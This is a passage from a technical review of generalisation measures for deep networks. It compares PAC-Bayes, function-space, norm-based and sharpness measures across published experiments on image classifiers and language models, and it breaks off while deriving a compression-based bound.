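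The PAC-Bayes bound with equal noise, measured from zero, is steadier than the path norm, and Zhang and Louis chose it for closer study because of its good reputation. But it barely responds to the data. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 with the same settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The test errors clearly differed, from lowest on MNIST to highest on CIFAR-10, but the bound had nearly the same value for all three.

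The bound also responds weakly to random labels. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the share of random labels grew. With SGD at the same learning rate, it stayed between 12 and 13. Changing the optimiser moved the bound much more than corrupting the labels did.

In another test, Zhang and Louis shuffled the pixels of MNIST images independently, which destroys any pattern a network could learn. For each architecture they report four networks trained on 10,000 intact images and four trained on shuffled ones, using two optimisers and two rules for choosing the final weights. Pairing each intact network with each shuffled one gives 16 pairs. The test errors in every pair differ by more than 40 percentage points, so ordering them should be easy. Counting from their figures, the measures reverse this many pairs:

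| Measure | Fully connected network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Function-space bound | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

For the ResNet-50 on intact images, the PAC-Bayes bound was about 15 with SGD and 4.5 with Adam. On shuffled images, it fell slightly to about 13 and 4.1, even though the test error rose to almost 50%. These are serious failures on an easy comparison, although there were only sixteen pairs.

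### A bound on functions instead of weights

The function-space bound in the last row comes from Valle-Pérez and Louis. It applies to classification into two classes and starts from P(S), the probability that a network with random weights labels the whole training set S correctly. For m training examples, it is

−ln(1 − expected error) < [ ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (m − 1).

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and at least 1 − γ over the choice of network, if we draw the network at random from those that fit the training set.

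For the fully connected network and the 10,000 intact MNIST images, the bound is 14.2%, which corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10⁻⁶⁶⁰. This is far higher than the probability of matching all the labels with 10,000 coin flips, which is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, so the architecture favours functions that fit the digits even before training.

The bound follows the learning curve because ln(1/P(S)) is a sum with one term per training example. A random network that fits the first k examples gets the next one wrong with probability ε(k), its expected error after k examples, so the next example adds about ε(k) to the sum. Dividing the sum by the training-set size m gives roughly the average of the errors at all smaller sizes. If the error falls in proportion to k⁻ᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, this average is about 1/(1 − a) times the error at size m. For a = 0.5, the bound is about twice the error at every large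 training-set size, so the two fall at the same rate.

Working with functions also avoids the rescaling problem, because all sets of weights that compute the same function count as one. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights that produce them.

Nobody can compute P(S) exactly for a large network. Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate it by treating the network as infinitely wide, so its random outputs follow a Gaussian process, a well-understood distribution over functions. They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets, merging the classes into two groups. The bound tracked differences in data difficulty, training-set size and architecture well. It also ordered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly in Zhang and Louis's tests.

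The bound doesn't use the trained weights, so two networks with the same architecture and training data get the same value, whatever optimiser, learning rate or batch size was used to train them. It therefore can't rank the old and new releases of ResNet-152, and neither release meets its assumption of zero training error. The infinite-width approximation also removes the effect of width. The bound predicts how hard a task is for an architecture better than it ranks trained networks.

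### Objections to the stress tests

Some optimisers find solutions that generalise better than others, so a measure should arguably respond to the optimiser. Zhang and Louis agree, but say they object to measures responding to changes that leave the test error and the predictions essentially the same. Most of their experiments don't fully establish that the predictions stay the same, because two networks with equal test error can make different mistakes. The weight-inflation test does, because the theorem guarantees identical predictions.

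Defenders of measures computed from trained weights can also point to improved versions, such as sharpness with perturbations scaled to the weights. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested improved versions and still found reversed trends. But their instability scores partly support the defenders, because the inverse margin and the measures with proportional noise typically varied by about 10% to 30% in the comparison where the path norm varied by a factor of three.

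The function-space bound may be stable because it leaves out so much, including data augmentation, finite width and the training process. It also applies to a randomly drawn network rather than the one people use. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and describe the bound as a calibration tool. They are also sceptical of compression bounds, whose tightness they attribute mainly to the compressed network's training error.

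A fragile measure can still rank networks better than chance on average. In the 2019 grid, which mixed three optimisers, the path norm ordered 69% of pairs correctly. But the stress tests make it risky to assume that it will rank networks as well under another training recipe.

### Keeping sharpness and complexity apart

A measure may also do badly because it combines two useful quantities into one number. The PAC-Bayes bound combines the norm of the weights with sharpness in a fixed formula, and removing the norm barely changed the correlation in the 2019 grid. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the formula is the problem. They keep sharpness and complexity separate and test 16 combinations.

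Their classical measures of sharpness use the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights, which describes the effect of infinitely small perturbations. The large-scale versions use perturbations of a definite size. In the main one, every weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 times its own size, and

sharpness = (average loss with noise − loss without noise) / σ².

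The complexity measures are the parameter norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and a newer quantity, the function norm. The function norm is calculated from the scores the network gives every class on a fixed set of reference images. Each image's average score is subtracted from its class scores, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't affect the predicted probabilities. The function norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of these centred scores. For one image with scores 5, 1 and 0, the average is 2, the centred scores are 3, −1 and −2, and the norm is √14, or about 3.7. Rescaling the layers without changing the outputs can't change the function norm, because it depends only on the outputs.

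Cheng and colleagues then count contradictions. If one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another, it should have the smaller gap. They call such a pair a candidate pair, and the Pareto contradiction rate is

contradiction rate = candidate pairs with the gaps in the wrong order / all candidate pairs.

Take four invented networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
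|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |

B is less sharp than C but more complex, so this pair doesn't count, which leaves five. B and C are both lower than D on both measures but have larger gaps, so two of the five pairs are contradictions, a rate of 40%.

Cheng and colleagues trained 48 to 60 networks in each of 12 settings. In each setting they fixed the dataset, architecture and optimiser, and varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per setting. The table gives contradiction rates for some of the settings and one pool.

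| Networks | Parameter norm, classical sharpness | Parameter norm, large-scale sharpness | Function norm, classical sharpness | Function norm, large-scale sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 with batch normalisation, AdamW | 28.9% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer without normalisation, AdamW | 24.5% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 12.8% |
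| WideResNet without normalisation, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled, SGD | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Larger perturbations usually help a lot. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, they turn a combination that does no better than chance into one that is rarely wrong. The choice between average curvature and curvature in the worst direction usually matters much less.

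When Cheng and colleagues pool ResNet18 and VGG13, each with and without batch normalisation, the parameter norm does badly and the function norm does very well. No combination of measures they tried works for the WideResNet without normalisation. They leave open whether better measurements would fix this or whether generalisation in that network depends on something else.

With 16 combinations to choose from, most settings are likely to have at least one that looks good, so it is fairer to fix one combination in advance. Large-scale average sharpness with the function norm still has a good record, with a contradiction rate below 7% in nine of the 12 settings and rates of 9.4%, 12.8% and 31.3% in the other three.

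### What the contradiction rate leaves out

These percentages aren't comparable with the disagreement rates in earlier sections, because they omit every pair on which sharpness and complexity disagree. Those are likely to be the harder pairs.

We can work out how many pairs are missing. Let s and c be the ordinary disagreement rates of sharpness and complexity over all pairs, p the contradiction rate, and f the share of pairs that count. On a contradictory pair, both measures are wrong. On a pair that doesn't count, exactly one of them is wrong. If there are no ties,

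s + c = 2pf + (1 − f), so f = (1 − s − c) / (1 − 2p).

In the pool of four architectures, large-scale sharpness alone is wrong on 36.1% of pairs and the function norm alone on 12.0%. When the two measures agree, they are wrong on 2.1% of pairs. Together, these error rates imply that they agree on about 54% of all pairs, so the 2.1% does not apply to the other 46%. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, the 3.4% error rate obtained with the parameter norm applies to only about 48% of pairs.

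Some of the improvement would occur even if the two measures' errors were independent. Suppose each measure is wrong on 30% of pairs. Both are then right on 49% of pairs and both wrong on 9%, so the contradiction rate among the pairs on which they agree is 9/58, or 16%. The same calculation gives about 7% for the function norm in the pool and 12% for the parameter norm on ResNet18 without batch normalisation. The observed rates are lower, at 2.1% and 3.4%, so sharpness and complexity seem to complement each other.

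Ranking all the networks in the pool still requires deciding the remaining pairs. Following the function norm alone gives a disagreement rate of 12.0%. By the same arithmetic, the function norm is wrong on about 24% of the pairs where sharpness disagrees with it. Sharpness is therefore useful as a warning that the function norm may be wrong, but it doesn't by itself give a better complete ranking.

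Cheng and colleagues also report ordinary disagreement rates for each measure on its own, and these can be set beside the earlier results:

| Measure | ResNet18 | ResNet18 without batch normalisation | Four architectures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 14.0% | 36.4% | 39.4% |
| Path norm | 8.3% | 39.1% | 47.2% |
| Product of spectral norms | 48.7% | 46.2% | 43.2% |
| Classical sharpness | 55.4% | 63.4% | 68.9% |
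| Large-scale sharpness | 13.3% | 19.1% | 36.1% |
| Function norm | 25.7% | 16.2% | 12.0% |

The path norm reverses only 8.3% of pairs on ResNet18 with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, or in the pool, its ranking is close to chance. A norm that ranks networks well within one architecture and training method can therefore be nearly useless outside them.

The function norm does best in the pool, partly because it orders networks more accurately when their architectures differ. Combining the pooled figure with the results for each architecture shows that it reverses about 19% of pairs with the same architecture, but only about 10% of pairs with different ones. The parameter norm reverses about 31% of pairs with the same architecture and 42% of pairs with different ones.

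### A gap in loss is not a gap in error

Another problem is that Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss. Cross-entropy loss depends on the size of the outputs, which the function norm measures.

In a network with two classes, suppose the predicted class always leads by g. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ) on a correct prediction and ln(1 + eᵍ) on a wrong one. Take a network that classifies every training image correctly and gets 10% of test images wrong, and then double all its outputs:

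| Quantity | Lead of 5 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Test loss | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Gap in loss | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gap in error | 10 points | 10 points |
| Function norm | N | 2N |

Every prediction is unchanged, so the gap in error is too, but the gap in loss and the function norm have both doubled. Cheng and colleagues would count this pair as a success for the function norm, although both networks make the same mistakes. Both would also pass their filter, which requires a training loss below a limit rather than the same loss for every network.

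Zhang and Louis note that continued training can produce such differences in scale. Networks trained for longer, or at a higher learning rate, may therefore have a larger function norm and a larger gap in loss with little change in error.

The same effect may help explain why larger perturbations work better. When the outputs grow, the training loss flattens around the trained weights, so classical sharpness falls while the gap in loss rises. By itself, classical average sharpness orders more than half of the pairs wrongly in 10 of the 12 settings. Large perturbations cause mistakes on the training images, and larger outputs increase the loss on those mistakes, so large-scale sharpness rises along with the gap in loss.

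The function norm could still rank networks by their gap in error, since networks with larger outputs may well make more mistakes. Recomputing the contradiction rates with error in place of loss, on networks stopped at the same training loss, would show how much of the result still holds.

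## Norms and sharpness in released and fine-tuned networks

People who download a network often get its weights without its training data, so they can compute norms but not margins, sharpness or a PAC-Bayes bound. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) computed norms for hundreds of released networks, mostly image classifiers, and compared them with test accuracies that others had reported. They didn't have the networks' training errors, so their results are about test accuracy, not the generalisation gap.

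### Scores from the weights alone

Take a layer with weight matrix W, and let λ stand for the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The eigenvalues add up to the squared Frobenius norm, and the largest one, λmax, is the squared spectral norm. For a network with L layers,

average log spectral norm = (1/L) · Σₗ log λmax,ₗ,

and the average log Frobenius norm works the same way.

A third score uses α, the exponent in the power-law curve λ^(−α) from the contest post-mortem. Martin and colleagues fit the curve to the eigenvalues above a cut-off, choosing the cut-off that gives the closest fit. Making a layer's weights ten times larger multiplies every eigenvalue by 100 but doesn't change α. Among nearly 10,000 weight matrices, 70% to 80% had an α between 2 and 4. Values far above 6 usually mean the curve fits badly.

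Weighted α brings the scale of the weights back in:

weighted α = (1/L) · Σₗ αₗ log λmax,ₗ.

If one layer has α = 2 and log λmax = 1, and another has α = 4 and log λmax = 2, the plain average of α is 3 and weighted α is (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Smaller values should mean a better network.

The table gives Kendall's τ between each score and the test error for four series of ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-1K is a larger set of ResNets from a different collection.

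| Series | Networks | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Martin and colleagues print all of these values with a minus sign. Their caption gives test error as the target, which would mean that networks with larger norms made fewer mistakes. But they plot the scores against accuracy and describe smaller norms as a sign of higher accuracy, so the values must be correlations with accuracy. The number of VGG networks is also doubtful. Their plot shows eight, which form 28 pairs, and a τ of 0.93 fits one reversed pair among those 28.

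The ResNet-1K result is the most informative because it covers 171 pairs of networks. The spectral norm reverses about 18 of them and weighted α about nine. The perfect scores are less informative because a random ordering of four networks has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. Among the five ResNets, each deeper network is more accurate, so counting layers would also give a τ of 1.

### Series where the norms fail

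Martin and colleagues also report τ for 27 combinations of architecture and dataset, this time with positive values meaning that the score rises with test error. Over the 27, τ averages 0.65 for the log Frobenius norm, 0.52 for the log spectral norm and 0.64 for weighted α. (Their own summary gives average τ values above 3, which is impossible for a rank correlation.) They conclude that the power-law scores do better than norms. By these averages, weighted α does better than the spectral norm but only about equals the much simpler Frobenius norm.

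The averages hide some clear failures:

| Series | Networks | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 12 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| SqueezeNext, ImageNet | 6 | 0.47 | −0.33 | 0.73 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.00 |
| WRN, SVHN | 4 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| ResNet, bird species | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| SENet, bird species | 6 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.20 |

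The spectral norm's most serious failure is probably on ShuffleNet, where it puts 30 of 66 pairs in the wrong order. The wide residual network (WRN) series have only six pairs each. Weighted α fails on the bird photographs, where both norms do very well.

The averages also make the norms look somewhat better than they are. Martin and colleagues removed two EfficientNets as outliers after looking at the plots, and dropped a whole series of ResNeXt networks because it showed no trend with the norms.

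Norms also gave the wrong order for two language models from OpenAI. GPT2-small has the same architecture and number of layers as the older GPT, but OpenAI trained it on more and better text. The better model has the larger norms:

| | GPT | GPT2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Average log Frobenius norm | 1.64 | 2.04 |
| Average log spectral norm | 1.72 | 2.54 |
| Weighted α | 7.01 | 9.62 |

Martin and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call scale collapse, in which some layers of a poorly trained network have abnormally small weights. Weighted α also fails because it includes the scale. The unweighted average of α ranks GPT and GPT2-small correctly because some of GPT's layers have an α as high as 12, while all of GPT2-small's are at most about 6. The amount of data may be another reason for the failure. Nagarajan and Kolter found that norms grow with the training set even as the test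 error falls, and GPT2-small had the larger training set.

A second, weaker example of scale collapse is a compressed ResNet-20. Its spectral norms were smaller on average than the original network's, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower, at 91.02% against 91.45%. With 10,000 test images, a difference of 0.43 points could easily be chance.

### Why the spectral results seem to conflict

In the 2019 grid of purpose-trained networks, the spectral bound ranked 77% of pairs in the wrong order, but on many released series the spectral norm ranks 80% or 90% of pairs correctly. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in the formulas and in the pools of networks.

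The biggest difference is that the bound multiplies the norms of the layers, whereas Martin and colleagues average their logarithms. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the product keeps growing as layers are added, while the average need not. Their figures for the larger GPT2 models show how much this matters. Multiplying each average by the number of weight matrices gives the sum:

| Model | Weight matrices | Average log spectral norm | Sum |
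|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98 | 2.58 | 253 |
| GPT2-large | 146 | 1.99 | 291 |
| GPT2-xl | 194 | 1.92 | 372 |

The average ranks the largest model as the simplest, and the sum ranks it as the most complex. Both use the same spectral norms.

Averaging the logarithms is almost the same as taking the root of the product, and taking the root corrected the spectral product's ranking by depth in the 2019 grid. The VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series also differ mainly in depth, so the two studies agree on depth.

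They differ on everything else. Taking the root did not correct the spectral product's failures on dropout, learning rate and batch size. Networks in a released series usually share most of their training recipe, so these failures have little chance to appear. I expect the average log spectral norm would do much worse in a pool that mixed several recipes for the same architecture, such as the old and new PyTorch releases.

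The results for the released ImageNet networks also use test error as the target instead of the generalisation gap. In the 2019 grid, where training errors were matched, the two gave nearly the same order. Nobody matched the training errors of the released networks, so a deeper one may have a lower test error just because it fits the training images better, and its gap could then be larger. We therefore can't infer from a high τ with test error how well the norm ranks these networks by gap.

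The treatment of batch normalisation may matter too. Jiang and colleagues merged it into the neighbouring weights before computing norms, while Martin and colleagues analysed the weight matrices almost unmodified.

### Gap or test score in Transformers

Yang, Theisen and colleagues tested both targets on the same networks in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022), whose 2023 conference version is titled *Test accuracy vs. generalization gap*. They trained 360 Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to translate German into English. They varied the depth from 4 to 8 layers and the training set from 160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs, and used five widths and eight learning rates. They measured test performance by the BLEU score, which compares a translation with a human one, and the gap by subtracting the BLEU score on test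 sentences from the score on training sentences.

Yang and colleagues compared 28 measures. Norms, margins and PAC-Bayes measures mostly depend on the scale of the weights. Measures of shape, such as α, describe the histogram of eigenvalues. Because many layers don't follow a pure power law, Yang and colleagues also fit an exponential curve, e^(−cλ), and a truncated power law, λ^(−b)e^(−cλ).

Most of the scale measures, including the PAC-Bayes ones, correlated well with the generalisation gap, but none predicted the test score satisfactorily, and many correlated with it in the wrong direction. The shape measures predicted the test score best, with the exponential fit first and the truncated power law second.

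This supports norms and PAC-Bayes measures as predictors of the gap, but the main comparison is an easy test. Yang and colleagues computed a rank correlation over the epochs of each training run, then examined how it was distributed over the 360 runs. Suppose a network scores 10 on training sentences and 9 on test sentences after one epoch, and 30 and 24 after ten. The gap has grown from 1 to 6, although the translations are much better. Weights usually grow during training too, so larger norms will accompany larger gaps but also better test scores, the opposite of what one would expect from a measure of poor generalisation. Even the number of epochs would rank the gaps perfectly in this example.

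Comparing finished networks that differ in one setting is a harder test. When only the learning rate or the width changed, the scale measures again correlated much better with the gap than with the test score. When the amount of data changed, they tracked the gap well only after being divided by the square root of the number of training sentences. This division is legitimate because it appears in the bounds, but it accounts for much of the correlation. The largest training set was 16 times the size of the smallest, so the division alone makes the measure four times smaller for the largest set than for the smallest. Several shape measures reached rank correlations close to 1 with the test score without this division.

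Shape measures can fail too. When Yang and colleagues added networks trained with very high learning rates, the overall trend became the opposite of the trend within groups, another case of Simpson's paradox. They argue that the theory behind α is meant for well-trained networks. This may be right, but it is hard to tell from a network's weights alone whether it was well trained.

Yang and colleagues then tested the measures on 51 released language models, including BERT, GPT2 and T5. They had no common test score, so they assumed that larger models in a series are better and checked whether the measures ranked them the same way. Shape measures mostly beat scale measures, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation. This assumed ranking is a weak substitute for quality, since the number of weights would match it almost perfectly by construction. It also doesn't measure the generalisation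 gap.

Results from 24 small BERT models, with six depths and four widths, show one reason for the modest scores. The exponential term of the truncated power law correctly ranked wider models higher but wrongly ranked shallower ones higher too. The distance between the fitted curve and the actual histogram gave the correct trend for both width and depth.

### Sharpness in vision transformers, CLIP and BERT

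Sharpness had looked better than norms in the 2019 grid, but those were small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested it on larger networks that other researchers had trained:

- 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with different augmentation, weight decay, dropout and learning rates. Their test errors run from 21.8% to 37.2%.
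- 54 similar transformers that first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection.
- 72 versions of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions: the original and 71 copies fine-tuned on ImageNet.
- 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differ only in the random seed.

They used adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbation of each weight to its size and so isn't affected by rescaling the layers. The worst-case version is

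max [loss(w + δ) − loss(w)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight,

and the average version replaces the maximum with the average over random noise. An algorithm searched for the worst perturbation in 20 steps, on batches of 256 training examples.

They computed each version with and without normalised outputs. Normalising means dividing each input's class scores by their standard deviation. Doubling all the outputs then has no effect on the normalised scores, which removes the scale problem that complicates Cheng and colleagues' results.

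The table gives τ with test error. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary test data and the second is for harder data. The harder data is ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, or, for BERT, sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning. All values use the middle of three perturbation sizes.

| Adaptive sharpness | Transformers from scratch | Transformers, ImageNet-21k | CLIP | BERT |
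|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, normalised | 0.08 / −0.07 | −0.48 / −0.51 | 0.04 / −0.41 | −0.09 / −0.09 |
| Worst case, not normalised | −0.42 / −0.41 | −0.10 / −0.07 | 0.20 / −0.58 | 0.04 / −0.13 |
| Average, normalised | 0.44 / 0.29 | −0.12 / −0.09 | −0.21 / −0.06 | −0.37 / −0.48 |
| Average, not normalised | −0.44 / −0.47 | −0.07 / −0.11 | 0.06 / −0.50 | −0.34 / −0.58 |

Only six of the 16 values for ordinary test data are positive, and one of the 16 for harder data. The measure with the best value, 0.44, ranks 28% of pairs wrongly in the first pool and most pairs wrongly in the other three. Without normalisation, it ranks 72% of pairs wrongly even in the first pool.

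The 50 copies of BERT have almost the same accuracy on ordinary data, so those results are a poor test of whether sharpness can rank them. On the harder sentences, their error rates range from about 45% to 95%, but no version of sharpness in the table puts more than half of the pairs in the right order.

These values are for test error, but Andriushchenko and colleagues also plotted worst-case sharpness against the generalisation gap for the transformers trained from scratch and for CLIP, and the correlations changed only slightly. This is some of the most direct evidence on the gaps of networks trained for other purposes, and it counts against worst-case sharpness as a predictor of those gaps.

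### What sharpness picks up instead

Andriushchenko and colleagues think sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. Higher learning rates tend to lead to flatter solutions. When a network trains from scratch, a high learning rate can also help it generalise, so sharpness and test error fall together. But when someone fine-tunes CLIP, a high learning rate damages features CLIP learned from a much larger dataset, so the network ends up flatter but does worse on unusual images.

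To check whether the problem was the large datasets, they trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. For these networks, test error and gap are nearly the same. Among ResNets with the same augmentation, sharpness tracked test error well. In the whole pool it didn't, and the result depended on the size of the perturbation. For worst-case adaptive sharpness:

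| Largest change in each weight | τ, not normalised | τ, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.2% | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.4% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.8% | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Larger perturbations help if the outputs keep their scale, as Cheng and colleagues also found, and hurt if they don't. Someone who chose among these eight versions after seeing the test errors could report disagreement as low as 35% or as high as 68%. For the transformers, the choice could not change the sign of τ, which was negative for all 48 combinations of definition and perturbation size, ranging from −0.04 to −0.68.

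A small model shows why no single definition may work. Let a linear predictor have weights βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where training adjusts u and v. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. Compare two predictors:

| Weights β | Average sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 |

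The two definitions rank the predictors in opposite orders. Average sharpness is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, because the predictor with a single nonzero weight is then more likely to be right, and worst-case sharpness is better when all inputs matter equally. Nobody knows which case applies to photographs. Even when Andriushchenko and colleagues knew that few inputs mattered and used average sharpness, τ was only around 0.8.

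### Newer definitions of sharpness

Several later papers accept that older sharpness measures fail on Transformers and try to repair them. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, blame the attention layers, which decide how much each part of the input affects the others. An attention layer uses two weight matrices, Q and K, only through the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix G,

(QG)(KG⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QGG⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ,

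so replacing Q with QG and K with KG⁻ᵀ changes the weights but not the network's output. Adaptive sharpness allows for rescaling individual weights, but G can also mix them. Da Silva and colleagues therefore define sharpness along curved paths, called geodesics, in a space that treats equivalent networks as the same. Approximating these paths by straight lines gives back the older adaptive measures.

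They report a strong correlation with generalisation for Transformers on both images and text, which makes the negative results of 2023 seem less conclusive about sharpness in general. To be useful for ranking, though, the correlation must also keep the same sign from one pool to the next, and the older measures did worst on this requirement.

*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) examines the sharpness of individual layers in networks whose weights lie between those of the original CLIP and a fine-tuned copy. The sharpness of the whole network does not track performance on unfamiliar kinds of images, but the sharpness of particular layers tracks it better. This is a narrow test because these networks differ much less from each other than separately trained ones do.

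Another proposal keeps only the shape of the curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, divide a layer's eigenvalues by their sum to get shares p₁, …, pₙ, and define

Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − q)) · ln Σᵢ pᵢ^q.

The order q determines how much the largest eigenvalues count. For q = 0.5, the sharpness is −1.39 when four eigenvalues have equal shares of their total, and −0.50 when the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so uneven curvature counts as sharper. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by ten does not change the sharpness.

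In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets and small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with different optimisers, learning rates and weight decay. Rényi sharpness had a higher τ with the gap in loss than the older measures did. But for each layer they plotted the result for the order q that gave the highest correlation, which makes Rényi sharpness look better than it would with q fixed in advance. They gave two rival measures a similar advantage by searching 13 perturbation sizes. They also proposed choosing q from the shape of the eigenvalue histogram, which matched the best q in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A fairer test would apply this rule to new networks without looking at their gaps.

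Zhang and colleagues prove bounds containing Rényi sharpness, but the bounds hardly support its use for ranking. In one of them, it enters through

√[ (½ × Rényi sharpness + other terms) / (2(N − 1)) ],

where N is the number of training examples. For a layer of 10,000 weights, Rényi sharpness can vary only between −ln 10,000, or about −9.2, and 0. With 50,000 training examples, this can change the square root by at most 0.007. Differences between networks in the other terms could easily be larger.

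The repairs also assume that better networks are flatter in some sense, but common training methods don't always make better networks flatter. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that regularisers, which are meant to improve generalisation, often increase sharpness. Among vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, data augmentation gave the best results, either alone or with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat solutions. Those networks were also the sharpest, so ranking by sharpness would put them last.

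## Nonvacuous bounds for compressed and randomised image classifiers

Most of the bounds in the experiments so far are vacuous, so researchers could use them only to rank networks. From 2017 onwards, several groups computed PAC-Bayes bounds that rule out some error rates for image classifiers. They bounded the error of a surrogate network, made by adding noise to the original network's weights or compressing them.

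### Random weights on MNIST

Langford and Caruana computed nonvacuous PAC-Bayes bounds in 2001, but only for networks with two hidden units. They tested how much noise each weight could tolerate on its own. This test doesn't work for a large network, where almost any single weight can change without affecting the training error.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to find the noise levels instead. They first trained a network normally on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then gave each weight its own Gaussian noise and adjusted the weights and noise levels together to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound, with the prior centred on the initial weights. The resulting randomised network draws new weights for every prediction.

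The final bound uses a sharper form of PAC-Bayes than the square-root formula. For two probabilities q and p, let

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(average training error ‖ average expected error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1).

For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the divergence KL(Q‖P) is 5,144. The right-hand side of the inequality is about 0.094, including a small term for choosing the width of the prior. The randomised network has a training error of 2.8%, so the inequality bounds its expected error at 16.1%. The square-root formula would give a bound of about 24.5%. The measured test error was 3.4% for the randomised network and 1.8% for the original.

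The other networks have bounds between 17% and 23%. In the table, the gaps are in percentage points.

| Hidden layers | Gap, original network | Gap, randomised network | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 2 × 300 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 600 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 3 × 600 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 7,861 | 20.1% |
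| 2 × 1,200 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 50.1 | 39.1 | 201,131 | vacuous |

The bound easily separates the network trained on random labels from the other six. Among those six, it ranks three of the 15 pairs in the same order as the original networks' gaps and ten in the opposite order, with two ties. Compared with the randomised networks' gaps, it ranks five pairs correctly and eight incorrectly. These errors are weak evidence against the bound, because the gaps differ by at most 0.4 points and each test error has a sampling error of between 0.1 and 0.2 points. Even so, the bound varies by 6 points across networks that generalise almost equally well.

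### From file size to a bound

Engineers can often compress a trained network to a small fraction of its size with little loss of accuracy. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) derives a generalisation bound from the compressed size.

The derivation from PAC-Bayes is short. Before seeing the data, fix a code that describes each possible compressed network h with a string of ℓ(h) bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. For any such code, the sum of 2^(−ℓ(h)) over all networks is at most 1. We can therefore use the prior

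P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)) / Z, with Z ≤ 1,

which gives more probability to networks with shorter descriptions. Let the posterior Q put all its probability on the one compressed network ĥ that training and compression produced. The divergence is then

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(ĥ)) = ℓ(ĥ) ln 2 + ln Z ≤ ℓ(ĥ) ln 2.

Substituting this into the square-root form of PAC-Bayes gives the compression bound:

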